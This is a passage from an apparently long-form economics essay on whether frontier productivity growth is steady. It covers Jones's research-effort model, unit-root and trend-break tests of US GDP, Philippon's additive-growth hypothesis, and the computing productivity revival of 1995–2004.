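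His result becomes more relevant after population peaks. If women had 1.8 children on average, rather than the 2.1 needed to keep the population constant, each generation would be about 14 percent smaller than the last. With 30 years between generations, population would shrink by about 0.5 percent a year, as in the first example. But birth rates a century from now are very hard to predict, and a shrinking population could still increase its research effort for a time by putting a larger share of people into research.

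### What could keep research effort growing

According to Conversable Economist, Jones himself gives three reasons for optimism: more researchers in countries such as China and India, better use of talent, and AI. Each could raise research effort, but for different lengths of time.

China and India have more than a third of the world's people, but Fernald and Jones think the two countries contributed very little to technological progress at the frontier in the second half of the twentieth century. That has changed quickly in China. Its universities awarded almost no doctorates in science and engineering in 1978, but by 2010 they awarded 25 percent more than American universities did. Fernald and Jones expect the number of researchers worldwide to grow rapidly for at least several decades.

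If new researchers from these countries doubled the world's research effort, the level of technology would eventually rise 26 percent, as in the earlier example with β at 3. Spread over 50 years, that would add a little under half a percentage point to annual growth. It would offset a good part of the slowdown for two generations, but it can happen only once. The same UN projections show China losing more than half its population by 2100, so the largest new source of researchers may shrink.

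Talent that rich countries have neglected offers a similar gain. If nine out of ten researchers in a field are men, and women join until there are as many women as men, the field has 80 percent more researchers. With β at 3, its technology ends up about 22 percent more advanced. The benefit could be larger if discrimination had kept out people better suited to research than some of those already in it. But this source of growth is also used up once everyone with the ability to do research has the opportunity.

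The difficulty of finding ideas might also change. Jones's formula assumes that β stays the same, mainly because this fits the past and keeps the mathematics simple. Fernald and Jones sketch other possibilities, in which research becomes easier beyond some point, good and bad periods alternate as new general-purpose technologies arrive, or people run out of ideas. We can't tell from the historical record which is right, because it covers only the ideas already found. Growth could therefore be faster or slower than the formula predicts, which is a reason to widen the range of forecasts rather than to be optimistic.

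AI is the only one of the three that might not run out. If machines can do the work of researchers, research effort no longer depends on how many people there are. But if AI doubled each researcher's productivity and then stopped improving, the gain would be one-off, just as it would be from doubling the number of researchers. To keep technology growing at 1.3 percent a year while the number of human researchers grew by 0.5 percent, AI would have to keep raising each researcher's output by 3.5 percent a year, which means doubling it every 20 years.

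Computers have improved much faster than this requires, but the requirement applies to the whole research process, including experiments, clinical trials and anything else that people still have to do themselves. Simulations of automated research give very different results depending on how much those tasks slow the research.

AI could also raise growth by replacing labour in the production of goods. In a simple model that Fernald and Jones use, income per person grows at the growth rate of technology divided by one minus capital's share of income. If technology grows by 1 percent a year, income per person grows by 1.5 percent when capital's share is one third and by 2 percent when it is one half. Automation that raised capital's share could therefore offset some of the slowdown in technology growth, even if AI contributed nothing to research. If capital could replace labour entirely, growth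 would accelerate without limit, much as in the models Davidson examined.

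## Whether frontier growth has really been constant

Hanson, Davidson and Jones disagree about where growth is heading, but all three accept that frontier growth has been roughly constant for about a century. Even that depends on how one averages the data. Ben-David and Papell (1994), in *The Great Wars, the Great Crash, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, describe two economists who reached opposite conclusions about American growth. Paul Romer compared 40-year averages and found that growth rose between 1840 and 1978, while Moses Abramovitz used moving averages and found that it slowed between 1870 and 1953. Choosing the periods by hand can change the answer, so economists have turned to tests that determine the periods from the data.

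### Trend breaks and unit roots

To test for a trend break, a researcher fits a straight line to the logarithm of income per person and lets the line jump or change slope in a chosen year. The researcher then tries every other year and keeps the one that gives the best fit. Some year will always improve the fit a little, even if the trend never changed, so the improvement is evidence of a break only if it is larger than a search over many years would produce by chance.

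Papell and Prodan (2014), in *Long run time series tests of constant steady-state growth*, distinguish three possible outcomes. Suppose an economy that grows at 2 percent a year loses 10 percent of its income in a crisis. If it later returns to its earlier growth path, it has followed one linear trend. If it goes back to growing at 2 percent but never makes up the loss, it has had a level shift. If it grows at 2.5 percent from then on, it has had a growth shift, and within 22 years it will be richer than if the crisis had never happened.

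A related question is whether shocks fade. Call the percentage distance between actual income and the trend line the gap:

gap this year = ρ × gap last year + this year's shock

If ρ is 0.85, a 10 percent loss shrinks to 4.4 percent after five years and 2 percent after ten. If ρ is exactly 1, the loss never shrinks, and economists say the series has a unit root. The economy then has no trend line to return to. Each year it grows from its current level at its average rate, plus or minus a shock.

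An economy with a unit root can still grow at 2 percent on average for centuries, but long forecasts are much less certain because the shocks add up. If annual shocks have a standard deviation of 5 percent, a forecast of income 50 years ahead will typically be off by about 35 percent with a unit root, compared with less than 10 percent if ρ is 0.85.

In 1989 the economist Pierre Perron pointed out that a trend with a single break is hard to distinguish from a series with permanent shocks. Most researchers therefore now allow for breaks when they test for a unit root.

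### Most rich countries sped up

Ben-David and Papell tested 16 rich countries, using Angus Maddison's estimates of income per person, which mostly run from 1870 to 1989. They allowed each country one break and chose the year that gave the strongest evidence against a unit root. The break came around the Second World War in Japan and most of continental Europe, around the First World War in Britain, Finland and Sweden, and between 1927 and 1929 in Australia, Canada and the United States. Growth was faster after the break in 15 of the 16 countries, and on average it was about two and a half times as fast.

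Some of this was recovery from war and depression. To exclude it, Ben-David and Papell extended each country's old trend line and left out the years before income returned to it. In the 14 countries with such a recovery period, later growth still averaged 2.95 percent a year, compared with 1.43 percent on the old lines. Following the economist Mancur Olson, Ben-David and Papell suggest that upheaval may have broken up interest groups that had been blocking change. In support, they find that the countries with the largest falls in income had the largest increases in growth.

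But the adjustment removes only the growth that returned a country to its own pre-war trend. When French or Japanese income got back to that trend, the country still had many American methods left to adopt. Faster growth after that point could therefore be catch-up growth, so it is weak evidence about the frontier.

American growth changed much less. Income per person had returned to its old line by 1940, and afterwards it grew at 1.9 percent a year, compared with 1.7 percent on the old line. Canada's grew at 2.3 percent, compared with 2.4 percent on its old line.

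Ben-David, Lumsdaine and Papell (2001), in *Unit Roots, Postwar Slowdowns and Long-Run Growth*, repeated the exercise on the same data with two breaks per country. They put the American breaks in 1929 and 1955. American growth was 1.77 percent until 1929, 2.13 percent until 1955 and 1.85 percent after that. British growth was 1.12 percent until 1918, 1.13 percent until 1945 and 2.13 percent after that. Across all 16 countries, growth in the last period was roughly double that in the first, but in the United States it was only 5 percent higher. They warn against building theories of growth on the American case.

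They also concede that nobody can distinguish a permanent rise in growth from a very long transition using one country's income alone. This is a serious limitation, because the other countries took decades to catch up with the United States.

Two later papers used methods meant to work whether or not shocks fade: *Unit Roots, Level Shifts and Trend Breaks in Per Capita Output* (Kejriwal and Lopez, 2010) and *Characterizing economic growth paths based on new structural change tests* (Sobreira, Nunes and Rodrigues, 2013). The table compares the results.

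| Test | Data | United States | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-David and Papell | 16 countries, to 1989 | break in 1929, then a return to the old path | faster growth after the break in 14 of 15 |
| Ben-David and colleagues | 16 countries, to 1989 | breaks in 1929 and 1955, growth little changed overall | growth roughly doubled on average |
| Kejriwal and Lopez | 19 countries, 1870–2006 | one level shift | growth shifts in 13 |
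| Sobreira and colleagues | 23 countries, 1870–2008 | one linear trend | growth shifts in 8, level shifts in 6 |
| Papell and Prodan | OECD and Asian countries, about 139 years | one linear trend | one linear trend in Canada, level shifts in 3 OECD countries, growth shifts in 7 OECD and 4 Asian countries |

None of these researchers finds a large, lasting change in American growth. They disagree about whether the American economy returns to a fixed trend line, and about how to classify nearly all other countries.

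### The Depression and the war

Much of the disagreement about the United States comes from the years 1930 to 1945. In *The Uncertain Trend in U.S. GDP*, Nelson and Murray (1997) point out that output was about four times as volatile in those years as it was after the war. To see whether such a disturbance could make the tests give the wrong result, they generated artificial series in which every ordinary shock was permanent. They then lowered output by up to a third in 1930 alone and returned it to its path in 1931.

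The tests often wrongly indicated that these series followed a fixed trend, and the deeper the dip, the more often this happened. Even without a dip, one widely used procedure found a jump in the trend that looked statistically significant in over 90 percent of the artificial series, although none of them contained a jump.

The early data may also be biased towards a fixed trend. For the years before official accounts began, historians estimated output in benchmark years, drew trend lines between them, and added fluctuations based on indicators such as commodity output. A series built this way is likely to look as if it keeps returning to a trend, and Nelson and Murray would be surprised if the method had no effect on the tests.

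An analysis of only postwar data found no support for a fixed trend. A fixed trend would have put the economy 8 percent below trend in 1994, which would imply an implausibly long slump.

Papell and Prodan, in *The Uncertain Unit Root in U.S. Real GDP*, answer this criticism using total output from 1870 to 1998. They let the trend drop in 1929 and rise by the same amount in 1940, which returns it to its pre-1929 line. This fits the data well. They then simulated 5,000 series with permanent shocks plus a burst of temporary turbulence between 1930 and 1945. In 5 percent of these series, the evidence for a fixed trend was as strong as in the real data. That is at the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the case for a fixed American trend narrowly survives the criticism.

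Kejriwal and Lopez are more sceptical. Most earlier tests allow for breaks only if shocks fade, so they can misclassify a series with permanent shocks and one real break as a trend that is fixed apart from breaks. After correcting for this, Kejriwal and Lopez found no significant evidence against a unit root in any of their 19 countries, including the United States. They treat this as strong evidence that shocks are permanent. That seems to go too far, because it is hard to distinguish a ρ of 1 from 0.95 with 137 annual observations, and at 0.95 half of a loss would be gone after about 14 years.

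More recent data support the sceptics. If ρ were 0.85, less than a tenth of the income shortfall from the 2008–09 slump would have remained in 2025, yet American GDP per person was about 12 percent below a 2 percent trend drawn from 2007. Income may have been somewhat above trend in 2007, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Either some shocks are permanent or the trend has changed, and the data in these tests end too early to help determine which.

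### How many breaks, and what counts as one

The results for other countries, such as Japan, depend heavily on definitions. Kejriwal and Lopez estimate that Japan's income per person grew by about 1.7 percent a year before the end of the Second World War, 7.6 percent from then until 1973, and 2.8 percent afterwards. They call this a growth shift. Sobreira and colleagues compare only the first and last periods. They can't rule out that growth was the same in both, so they classify Japan's case as a level shift.

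By the same logic, they place Austria on a single linear trend. Ben-David and colleagues put Austrian growth at almost 9 percent a year between 1944 and 1959, but its later path fits an extension of its earliest one well enough. This definition is reasonable for judging whether an economy eventually returns to its old path, but less helpful for judging whether growth can change a lot for 15 years.

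The estimates also depend on whether the number of breaks is chosen in advance. Ben-David and colleagues assumed two breaks for Australia and estimated growth rates of 1.31, 0.65 and 1.87 percent. Kejriwal and Lopez first tested whether Australia had any breaks, found none, and estimated a single rate of 1.4 percent. In the American data, the second break comes in 1955 if both breaks can change the slope, but in 1940 if they can change only the level.

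Sobreira and colleagues find growth shifts in 35 percent of the countries they study, while Kejriwal and Lopez find them in 68 percent of theirs. Such disagreements make the country counts poor evidence about growth in general. The American result is more informative because it changes little from one method to the next.

### Income is steadier than productivity

All of these tests use total GDP or GDP per person. American productivity growth has been less steady. Growth in business output per hour halved after 1973, while growth in GDP per person fell by less than a third.

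Changes in hours worked can hide a shift of this kind. Suppose output per hour grows by 3 percent a year while hours per person fall by 0.5 percent, so income per person grows by about 2.5 percent. If productivity growth then drops to 1.5 percent while hours per person start to rise by 0.3 percent a year because more people take jobs, income per person still grows by about 1.8 percent. Productivity growth has halved, but someone testing GDP per person for a trend break would probably miss it.

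A slowdown can also be hard to detect in a long series that includes much larger disturbances. Ben-David and colleagues note that if a test allows only one break in data going back to 1870, it always places that break at the wars or the Depression. They cite a 1998 study in which Jushan Bai, Robin Lumsdaine and James Stock avoided the problem by using only post-war quarterly data and looking for a break common to American output, consumption and investment. They dated the break to early 1969, with a 90 percent confidence interval from the second quarter of 1966 to the end of 1971. American growth therefore looks constant over 120 years, but appears to have slowed when the same kind of test covers only the post-war decades.

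### How large a change could go unnoticed

Failing to find a change in growth is weak evidence if the test would probably have missed one. Suppose annual growth has a standard deviation of 5 percent and each year's growth is independent of the last, which means that shocks are permanent. An economist compares average growth in one 75-year period with average growth in the next. The standard error of the difference is:

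5 × √(1/75 + 1/75) ≈ 0.8 percentage points

The difference has to be about twice that, or 1.6 points, to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. If growth really rose from 2 to 3 percent, the economist would have less than a one in four chance of detecting it. To have an 80 percent chance, the economist would need almost 400 years of data on each side of the change. This is why Jones could not rule out a large change in the actual American data.

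The answer is very different if shocks fade. With a ρ of 0.85, annual growth is about as volatile as before, and the two economies would be hard to tell apart on a chart of yearly growth rates. But the effects of good and bad years no longer accumulate. Average growth over 75 years is distorted only by how far income is from its trend at the beginning and at the end, typically a little under 10 percent. Spread over 75 years, that distortion is small, so the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.3 points. The economist would now detect a one-point rise in growth about nine times out of ten, because such a rise more than doubles income over 75 years, which no temporary shock of ordinary size could do.

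So the dispute over unit roots matters when using the American record to argue about future growth. If shocks fade, the record rules out, with some confidence, a lasting change of one percentage point in the growth rate, though a half-point change could easily go unnoticed. If shocks are permanent, the underlying rate could have risen or fallen by a full point and no one could prove it. Even then, the best estimate is that the rate changed little, because the measured averages are close together.

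Over shorter periods the problem is worse, even though growth has been less volatile since the war. If annual growth has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, about what Nelson and Murray assume for the post-war economy, an 18-year average has a standard error of 0.6 points. The drop to less than 1.3 percent since 2007 could therefore be due to chance. A rise to 3 percent would have to last about 24 years before this kind of test could clearly distinguish it from chance.

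### Choosing the United States with hindsight

Economists study the United States because it ended up at the frontier, partly because no disaster set it back permanently. If 16 countries all grew at 2 percent a year, but each had a 50 percent chance in every half-century of a disaster that set it back permanently, about two would escape disaster for 150 years by luck. Those two would be the richest. An economist who studied only the richest country would see uninterrupted 2 percent growth and might conclude that growth is naturally steady.

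The United States and Canada, where Papell and Prodan find a single trend, were far from the fighting in both world wars. Their steady growth may be due as much to geography as to how technology advances.

Choosing the frontier country in hindsight favours countries that avoided collapse, but not countries that failed to speed up. If some large economy had matched American income in 1950 and grown at 3 percent a year since then instead of 2, it would now be about twice as rich as the United States, and economists would call it the frontier. Selection therefore weakens the evidence that frontier growth resists disasters, but it does much less to explain why frontier growth hasn't accelerated.

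One remedy is to follow whichever country was ahead at the time. Ben-David and Papell report that Romer did this with Maddison's data and found that growth in the leading countries had risen since 1700. British income per person grew by only about 1.1 percent a year between 1870 and 1918, though some of that slow growth may have been due to problems peculiar to Britain. In a series that switches from Britain to the United States around 1900, growth rises from about 1 percent a year to about 2 percent. On that series, growth has been steady for about 125 years instead of 155, and the late nineteenth century is part of the earlier acceleration.

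## Whether productivity grows by a constant percentage or a constant amount

Tests for trend breaks fit straight lines to the logarithm of income, so they assume that growth between breaks is a constant percentage. Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, thinks this is the wrong shape for productivity. According to Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, TFP in the United States and nearly everywhere else rises by about the same amount each year, so its percentage growth rate keeps falling. With A for TFP and t for the number of years, the two models are:

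constant percentage: Aₜ = A₀ × (1 + g)ᵗ

constant amount: Aₜ = A₀ + b × t

If an index of TFP starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2 percent in the first year. After fifty years it reaches 200, and the same 2 points are only 1 percent. An index growing at a steady 2 percent would have reached 269 by then, and after another century it would be at about 1,950, while the first index would be at 400.

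Philippon finds that American TFP, set at 100 in 1947, has since gained about 2.45 points a year. That was growth of nearly 2.5 percent a year at first and about 1 percent sixty years later. On this view there was no productivity slowdown to explain, because productivity had never grown at the constant percentage rate economists were comparing it with.

### The forecasting tests

The two models are hard to tell apart over a few decades, and both fit American TFP from 1947 to 1983 about equally well. Philippon therefore compares their forecasts by extending each trend from 1983 to 2019. The constant-percentage forecast ends up far too high, while the constant-amount forecast stays close to actual TFP.

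He then repeats the exercise for each year from 1900, estimating the trend only from data available at the time. The exponential model's typical error is 24 percent larger than the additive model's ten years ahead, and 44 percent larger twenty years ahead.

The revised *Additive Growth* (Philippon 2023) tested whether this could be luck by simulating 5,000 economies in which TFP grew exponentially, with the average growth and volatility of post-war America. The additive model still forecast better in about a quarter of them, but its advantage was as large as in the real data in only 2 percent of all the economies and 4 percent of those that happened to slow down. The test is evidence against growth at a constant percentage. It is weaker evidence against exponential growth whose rate drifted down for some other reason, because every simulated economy had a fixed average growth rate.

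The additive model also forecast better in all 23 countries for which Philippon had long series, and the exponential model's errors were 30 to 60 percent larger on average. The most striking case is Taiwan, where TFP rose fivefold between 1955 and 2017. If TFP had risen by the same amount each year, its growth rate would have fallen from more than 6 percent to 1.3 percent, and a forecast that extrapolated the early rate would have been far too high.

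The amount is not constant everywhere, though. Measured in units where American TFP in 1947 is 100, the euro area gained 3.7 points a year up to 1990 and 1.6 afterwards. Japan's gain fell from 2.9 points to 1.2. The American gain rose slightly, from 2.3 to 2.7.

### Three breaks in four centuries

A single straight line can't describe the whole record, because it would put TFP at zero in the nineteenth century. Philippon allows the yearly gain to change occasionally, and finds one break in American data since 1890. His test puts the break in 1933, though it could have come any time from the late 1920s to the Second World War. He links it to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which firms were by then improving and using on a large scale. Tests on GDP per person had found no lasting change in growth around that time, but TFP, unlike GDP per person, accounts for the collapse in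 hours worked during the Depression.

He uses Britain as the earlier frontier, so the table combines the British series up to 1930 with the American series afterwards. The growth rates are calculated from his yearly gains and levels.

| Period | Points gained a year (1930 = 100) | TFP growth at the start | TFP growth at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1550–1650 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 1650–1830 | 0.1 | 0.35 percent | 0.2 percent |
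| 1830–1930 | 0.5 | 0.9 percent | 0.5 percent |
| 1930–2020 | 4.2 | 4.2 percent | 0.9 percent |

The ninefold jump in 1930 is partly a result of switching countries. In American data alone, the yearly gain rose a little more than threefold. The evidence for the earlier breaks is even weaker. Philippon had no British figures for hours or capital, so he estimated TFP from income per person, using assumptions he calls heroic. The break in 1650, a century before the usual date for the Industrial Revolution, may partly reflect people working longer hours. Growth before 1914 was also so slow that the two models make similar forecasts for most countries, and the early data therefore provide little evidence for one over the other.

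### The Bayesian comparison

Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, put the question more formally. In their draft of February 2026, both models have a trend that can drift from year to year. Each model produces a range of probabilities for TFP ten years ahead, and scores well if it gave a high probability to the value that occurred. The scores are logarithms, added up over time. If D is the additive model's lead, the weights on the two models are in the ratio:

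additive ÷ exponential = (0.1 ÷ 0.9) × e^(0.25 × D)

The first term sets the starting weights, 90 percent on the exponential model and 10 percent on the additive model. The factor of 0.25 discounts the additive model's lead, because noise can easily produce a lead of 3. With this discount, a lead of 3 raises the additive model's weight to 19 percent instead of 69 percent.

With American data, the weight stays near 10 percent until about the 1970s. It then climbs to almost 100 percent and remains there, apart from a short dip in the 2000s. Data from 1909 to 1949, the years Solow used in 1957, hardly change the weight, so his choice of an exponential model was reasonable at the time.

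A weight of nearly 100 percent is less conclusive than it sounds. Successive ten-year forecasts share nine of their ten years, so adding up their scores counts much of the same evidence several times, and the factor of 0.25 may not fully correct for this. The comparison also includes only two models, and Callum Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reject others in which TFP curves upward more gently than an exponential.

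They also found that professional forecasters seem to use the additive model. When converted to TFP, ten-year productivity forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters match the model closely. So do projections by the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the American president, except for optimistic ones covering 2017 to 2021.

This is weaker support, because additive and exponential growth barely differ over ten years. At a starting rate of 1.2 percent, TFP rises by 12 percent if it grows by a constant amount each year and by 12.7 percent if it grows by a constant percentage. A forecaster who believes in exponential growth, but lowers the rate whenever growth is slower than expected, would make much the same forecasts as one who believes in additive growth.

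The claims have become narrower since 2022. Philippon originally wrote that the additive model did better in every country with data. The February draft says it did better in most countries, and finds the evidence for China ambiguous because growth there took off around 1980. It names Ireland as the main exception, but its table of forecast errors shows Greece as the exception. The National Bureau of Economic Research version, listed in July by RePEc's *nep-gro New Economics Papers* (2026), puts the American evidence first. In its abstract, Callum Jones and colleagues call TFP growth in the United States "conditionally additive" and describe the international series only as consistent with that. The new wording fits the evidence better because it describes what to expect next given the current trend and allows for the trend to change.

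### How income can still look exponential

If total factor productivity (TFP) grows by a constant amount each year, income per person rises by increasing amounts, because firms respond to better technology by adding capital. Once they have fully adjusted, output per hour is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), where A is TFP and α is capital's share of income. If α is one third, the exponent is 1.5, so doubling TFP multiplies output per hour by about 2.8.

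The table applies this to the index that starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, assuming that capital always keeps up.

| Year | TFP | Output per hour | Its growth rate | Output per hour under steady 2 percent growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 3.0 percent | 100 |
| 35 | 170 | 222 | 1.8 percent | 200 |
| 70 | 240 | 372 | 1.3 percent | 400 |
| 105 | 310 | 546 | 1.0 percent | 800 |

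If output grows by a constant amount each year, it stays fairly close to the path of steady 2 percent growth for 70 years, although its growth rate more than halves. After that it falls well behind, unless something raises the yearly gain. According to Philippon, the yearly gain in the United States rose around 1930, and growth then began to slow again from a higher rate.

A chart of income that looks straight on a logarithmic scale therefore can't settle the dispute. Philippon fitted an exponential curve and a quadratic curve, which bends upward less sharply, to American GDP per person from 1890 to 2019. The quadratic fitted slightly better. By 2019 the exponential was about $8,000 too high, or 13 percent of actual income, but an error of that size looks small on a logarithmic scale.

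### The problem of units

Economists can express TFP in different units, and the choice affects whether it grows by a constant amount. If ordinary TFP goes from 100 to 200 to 300, the labour-augmenting version that Charles Jones uses goes from 100 to 283 to 520 for the same economy, which is not a constant increase. The choice doesn't affect whether TFP grows by a constant percentage, because if ordinary TFP grows at a steady 1 percent, the labour-augmenting version grows at a steady 1.5 percent.

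Philippon tested four definitions of productivity on American data since 1947: ordinary and labour-augmenting TFP, each with and without the contribution of education. He found no statistically significant trend in the yearly gain under any of them. The gain can't be constant under all four, so the data evidently can't identify the exact shape of growth. He prefers ordinary TFP with education included, partly because it is easier to forecast.

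The choice of definition affects forecasts for the distant future. Under his preferred definition, output per hour rises by ever larger amounts each year, even as its percentage growth fades. If labour-augmenting TFP rises in a straight line instead, the yearly gains eventually level off. Some of the rise in his preferred series also comes from schooling, so he accepts that future gains could be smaller if the educational progress of the twentieth century can't be repeated.

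It is much better established that the percentage growth rate has fallen than that productivity grows by a constant amount. In Philippon's data, TFP growth net of education fell from around 2 percent in the early 1950s to 0.5 percent after 2010, and the downward trend is clearly significant. Crafts and Mills, in *Predicting medium-term TFP growth in the United States*, also found a steady decline in trend growth, from 1.5 to 1.0 percent.

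### Do ideas add or multiply?

Philippon's explanation is that new ideas add to what people know without multiplying it. A microscope may help researchers find a new molecule that improves people's health. For growth to be exponential, the molecule would also have to help someone build a better microscope, and so on without end. He finds it hard to think of examples of this kind of feedback outside computing.

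He also asks what would have happened if the productivity boom of the 1930s had come 20 years earlier. If growth compounds forever, American output would now be twice as high, which he considers wildly implausible. Under additive growth it would be about 15 percent higher. This is a good argument against models like Romer's, but not against the semi-endogenous model, in which the effect of an early advance on the level of technology fades.

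In the equation used earlier, where new ideas per year equal θ × S × A^φ, additive growth means that φ is zero, provided research effort S is constant. But research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. If φ were zero, the yearly gain should have risen greatly too. Philippon concedes that his model doesn't solve this puzzle.

The semi-endogenous model can come close to his result through a different mechanism. With φ at −2, close to the value implied by the research-productivity studies, the yearly gain in TFP rises by only about 40 percent when TFP quadruples and research effort rises 23-fold. Gains could therefore stay nearly constant because ideas get harder to find while more and more people look for them.

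### What additive growth implies for the future

Additive growth most clearly contradicts the forecast of a lasting 2 percent. With population held constant, American output rises by 59 percent between 2020 and 2060 in Philippon's additive model, or about 1.2 percent a year, whereas it doubles in his exponential model. If growth is additive, the historical average of 2 percent would combine fast growth after the 1930s with slower growth before and since.

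Hanson's theory of rare jumps between growth modes fares better, because Philippon's breaks look much like changes of mode. In a combined model, Philippon gives a break a 0.5 to 1 percent chance each year and assumes that the new yearly gain is proportional to the level of TFP at that moment, so growth compounds from one break to the next. If a break came once a century and set the yearly gain at 2 percent of TFP at the time of the break, productivity would triple every century, which is exponential growth at an average of 1.1 percent a year.

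The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* finds the twentieth-century evidence compelling, but points out that growth over very long periods has been faster than exponential, so breaks should have become larger or more frequent. Random breaks with a fixed probability don't explain that, and Philippon has no theory of their size. His three breaks did get larger, which fits, but three are too few to establish a pattern. The post also asks why computers haven't produced a break and whether they still will.

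AI could produce the next break. Philippon thinks exponential growth in services is nearly impossible "short of a true AI revolution." But a break on the scale of the American one in the 1930s would leave growth far short of explosive. It would set the yearly gain at 3.3 percent of current TFP, so output per hour would grow by about 5 percent a year once capital had adjusted, and by half that 30 years later. Explosive growth would need a much larger break, or a lasting feedback from output to new ideas, which the additive model leaves out.

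In the additive model, percentage growth falls even if nothing goes wrong, because the same yearly gain is added to a larger total. Growth also slows in Charles Jones's account, but there the cause is that research inputs stop rising. Suppose research effort stopped growing today, with technology improving by 1.33 percent a year. If φ is zero, as in the additive model, technology would be 2.3 times its present level after a century. If φ is −2, it would be only 1.7 times. The additive model is therefore more hopeful about a world with a fixed number of researchers, but only if past gains did not depend on the growth of research.

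## What the information technology revival of 1995–2004 did to the trend

Computing is the best-documented case of a general-purpose technology spreading through a whole economy, so it is a good test of whether such a technology can change growth at the frontier. For decades it appeared to have no effect on growth. Around 1995, American output per hour began to grow almost twice as fast as before, but about ten years later its growth slowed again.

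### The Solow paradox

In a 1987 book review, Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Firms had been buying computers for about thirty years, yet productivity growth had fallen sharply, a puzzle economists came to call the productivity paradox, or the Solow paradox. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), the economic historian Paul David reports that TFP, adjusted for the changing quality of labour and equipment, grew by about 1.4 percent a year from 1890 to 1966 and by 0.04 percent a year from 1966 to 1989.

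Some economists thought the statistics were missing the gains, and they were partly right. A 24-hour telephone line for booking flights, for example, is an improvement that hardly shows up in GDP. Later official figures are also higher. In the data David had in 2000, output per hour grew by only 0.83 percent a year between 1988 and 1996. It grew by 1.6 percent a year in 1990–1995 in the later series Jones used, though that series covers slightly different years and industries.

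Others thought that enthusiasts had oversold computers. Daniel Sichel of the Federal Reserve worked out in 1997 how much computers could have contributed, by multiplying the growth of each kind of capital by its share of income. Hardware was growing by about 17 percent a year but earned only 0.9 percent of income. For software the figures were 15 percent and 0.7 percent:

0.009 × 17 + 0.007 × 15 ≈ 0.26 percentage points a year

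Computers hadn't raised growth because firms didn't have enough of them, but this doesn't explain why TFP growth had nearly stopped.

### The dynamo and the computer

David himself argued that the gains were real but would take decades to arrive. David (1990) compared the computer with the electric dynamo and pointed out that an observer in 1900 could have said about electricity what Solow said about computers. Edison had introduced central power stations in 1881, yet at the turn of the century only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a newsletter post about David's work. The factory share did not pass 50 percent until the 1920s.

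How factories used the motors mattered even more. At first, owners used an electric motor to drive the existing shafts and belts that carried power around the building, which added equipment without changing the factory's layout. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then redesign the whole factory and the way materials moved through it. David found that the spread of these individual motors was strongly associated with the surge in manufacturing TFP between 1919 and 1929.

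Part of the delay occurs because a new method adds most to growth after it accounts for more than half of production, long after people first notice it. Suppose electric machinery lets a factory make the same goods with a fifth fewer inputs. Between 1899 and 1904, electricity's share of factory power rose from about 5 to 11 percent. If the new method's share of production rises by the same amount in five years, average productivity grows by about 0.2 percent a year. Later on the S-shaped adoption curve, the method's share rises from 50 to 70 percent in five years, and average productivity grows by about 0.9 percent a year.

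Computers were still at the early stage in the 1980s. Their share of the services that American businesses got from equipment rose from 0.56 percent in 1979 to 4.9 percent in 1985 and 13.8 percent in 1990. Many firms added personal computers to their existing mainframes, often as expensive terminals, and kept work organised as before, much as factories had done when they first used electric motors. Employees produced better-looking letters and reports, and spent part of the time they saved learning to use the machines and fixing them.

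The economist Jack Triplett objected that computers had become cheaper far faster than electricity did, so electricity's timetable was irrelevant. David replied that the relevant price is that of computer services, including software, which fell by 7.9 percent a year between 1987 and 1993, while the price of electric power fell by 7.0 percent a year between 1899 and 1948. His choice of periods helps his case somewhat, because the price of electricity fell by only 1.3 percent a year in the 1890s, when it was about as new as computers were between 1987 and 1993. But his main point, that reorganising a factory or an office takes time, holds even if the new equipment costs very little.

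The comparison showed that 1990 was too early for disappointment, but he thought it could not show whether or when a boom would come.

### The size of the revival

In official figures for businesses outside farming, output per hour grew by about 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995. Growth rose to an average of 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 (Syverson 2016, *The Slowdown in Manufacturing Productivity Growth*), then fell to about 1.6 percent a year from 2004 to 2007.

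An extra 1.3 percentage points of growth a year for nine years left output per hour about 12 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. But even at its best, computing only brought productivity growth back to roughly the rate of the post-war boom. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh (2007), in *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence*, put growth in output per hour at 2.6 percent a year between 1948 and 1973.

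The revival is much harder to see in GDP per person, the series behind the 150-year trend. By Jones's figures, GDP per person grew by 2.1 percent a year between 1995 and 2007, compared with 1.8 percent in the two decades before and 2.0 percent since 1870. Growth in output per hour increased far more, but Americans worked fewer hours per person after 2000, which offset part of the gain.

### Making computers and using them

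Information technology (IT) can raise output per hour in several ways. Firms that make computers and chips become more productive. Computer and chip prices then fall, so other firms buy more computers and each worker has more equipment. DeLong calls the combination of these two effects the "near-consensus analysis" of the revival. Some buyers also find better ways to work, which raises TFP in industries that make no computers.

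Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, attribute about two-thirds of the speed-up between the first and second halves of the 1990s to the first two effects. Investment in IT by all kinds of firms accounts for nearly half of the speed-up, and more efficient production of computers and their chips for about a quarter. The result is more persuasive because they had used the same method in earlier work and found that IT contributed only modestly up to the early 1990s. Jorgenson and colleagues report that early studies across the profession also found IT relatively unimportant, and that economists changed their minds only after the investment boom of the late 1990s.

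Growth accounting assumes that a computer earns a normal return, so it credits a firm that spends more on computers with more output whether or not the firm uses them well. Evidence from individual industries is a better check on IT's contribution. Kevin Stiroh found in *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival* that industries that used IT most intensively had larger productivity gains than the others, and that nearly all the aggregate speed-up came from industries that made IT or used a lot of it.

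David Byrne, Oliner and Sichel returned to the question in 2013 with revised data and a longer period, and IT's direct share looks smaller in their results. The table gives these results in rounded percentage points a year.

| Source of growth in output per hour | 1974–1995 | 1995–2004 | 2004–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in IT | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| TFP in making IT | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
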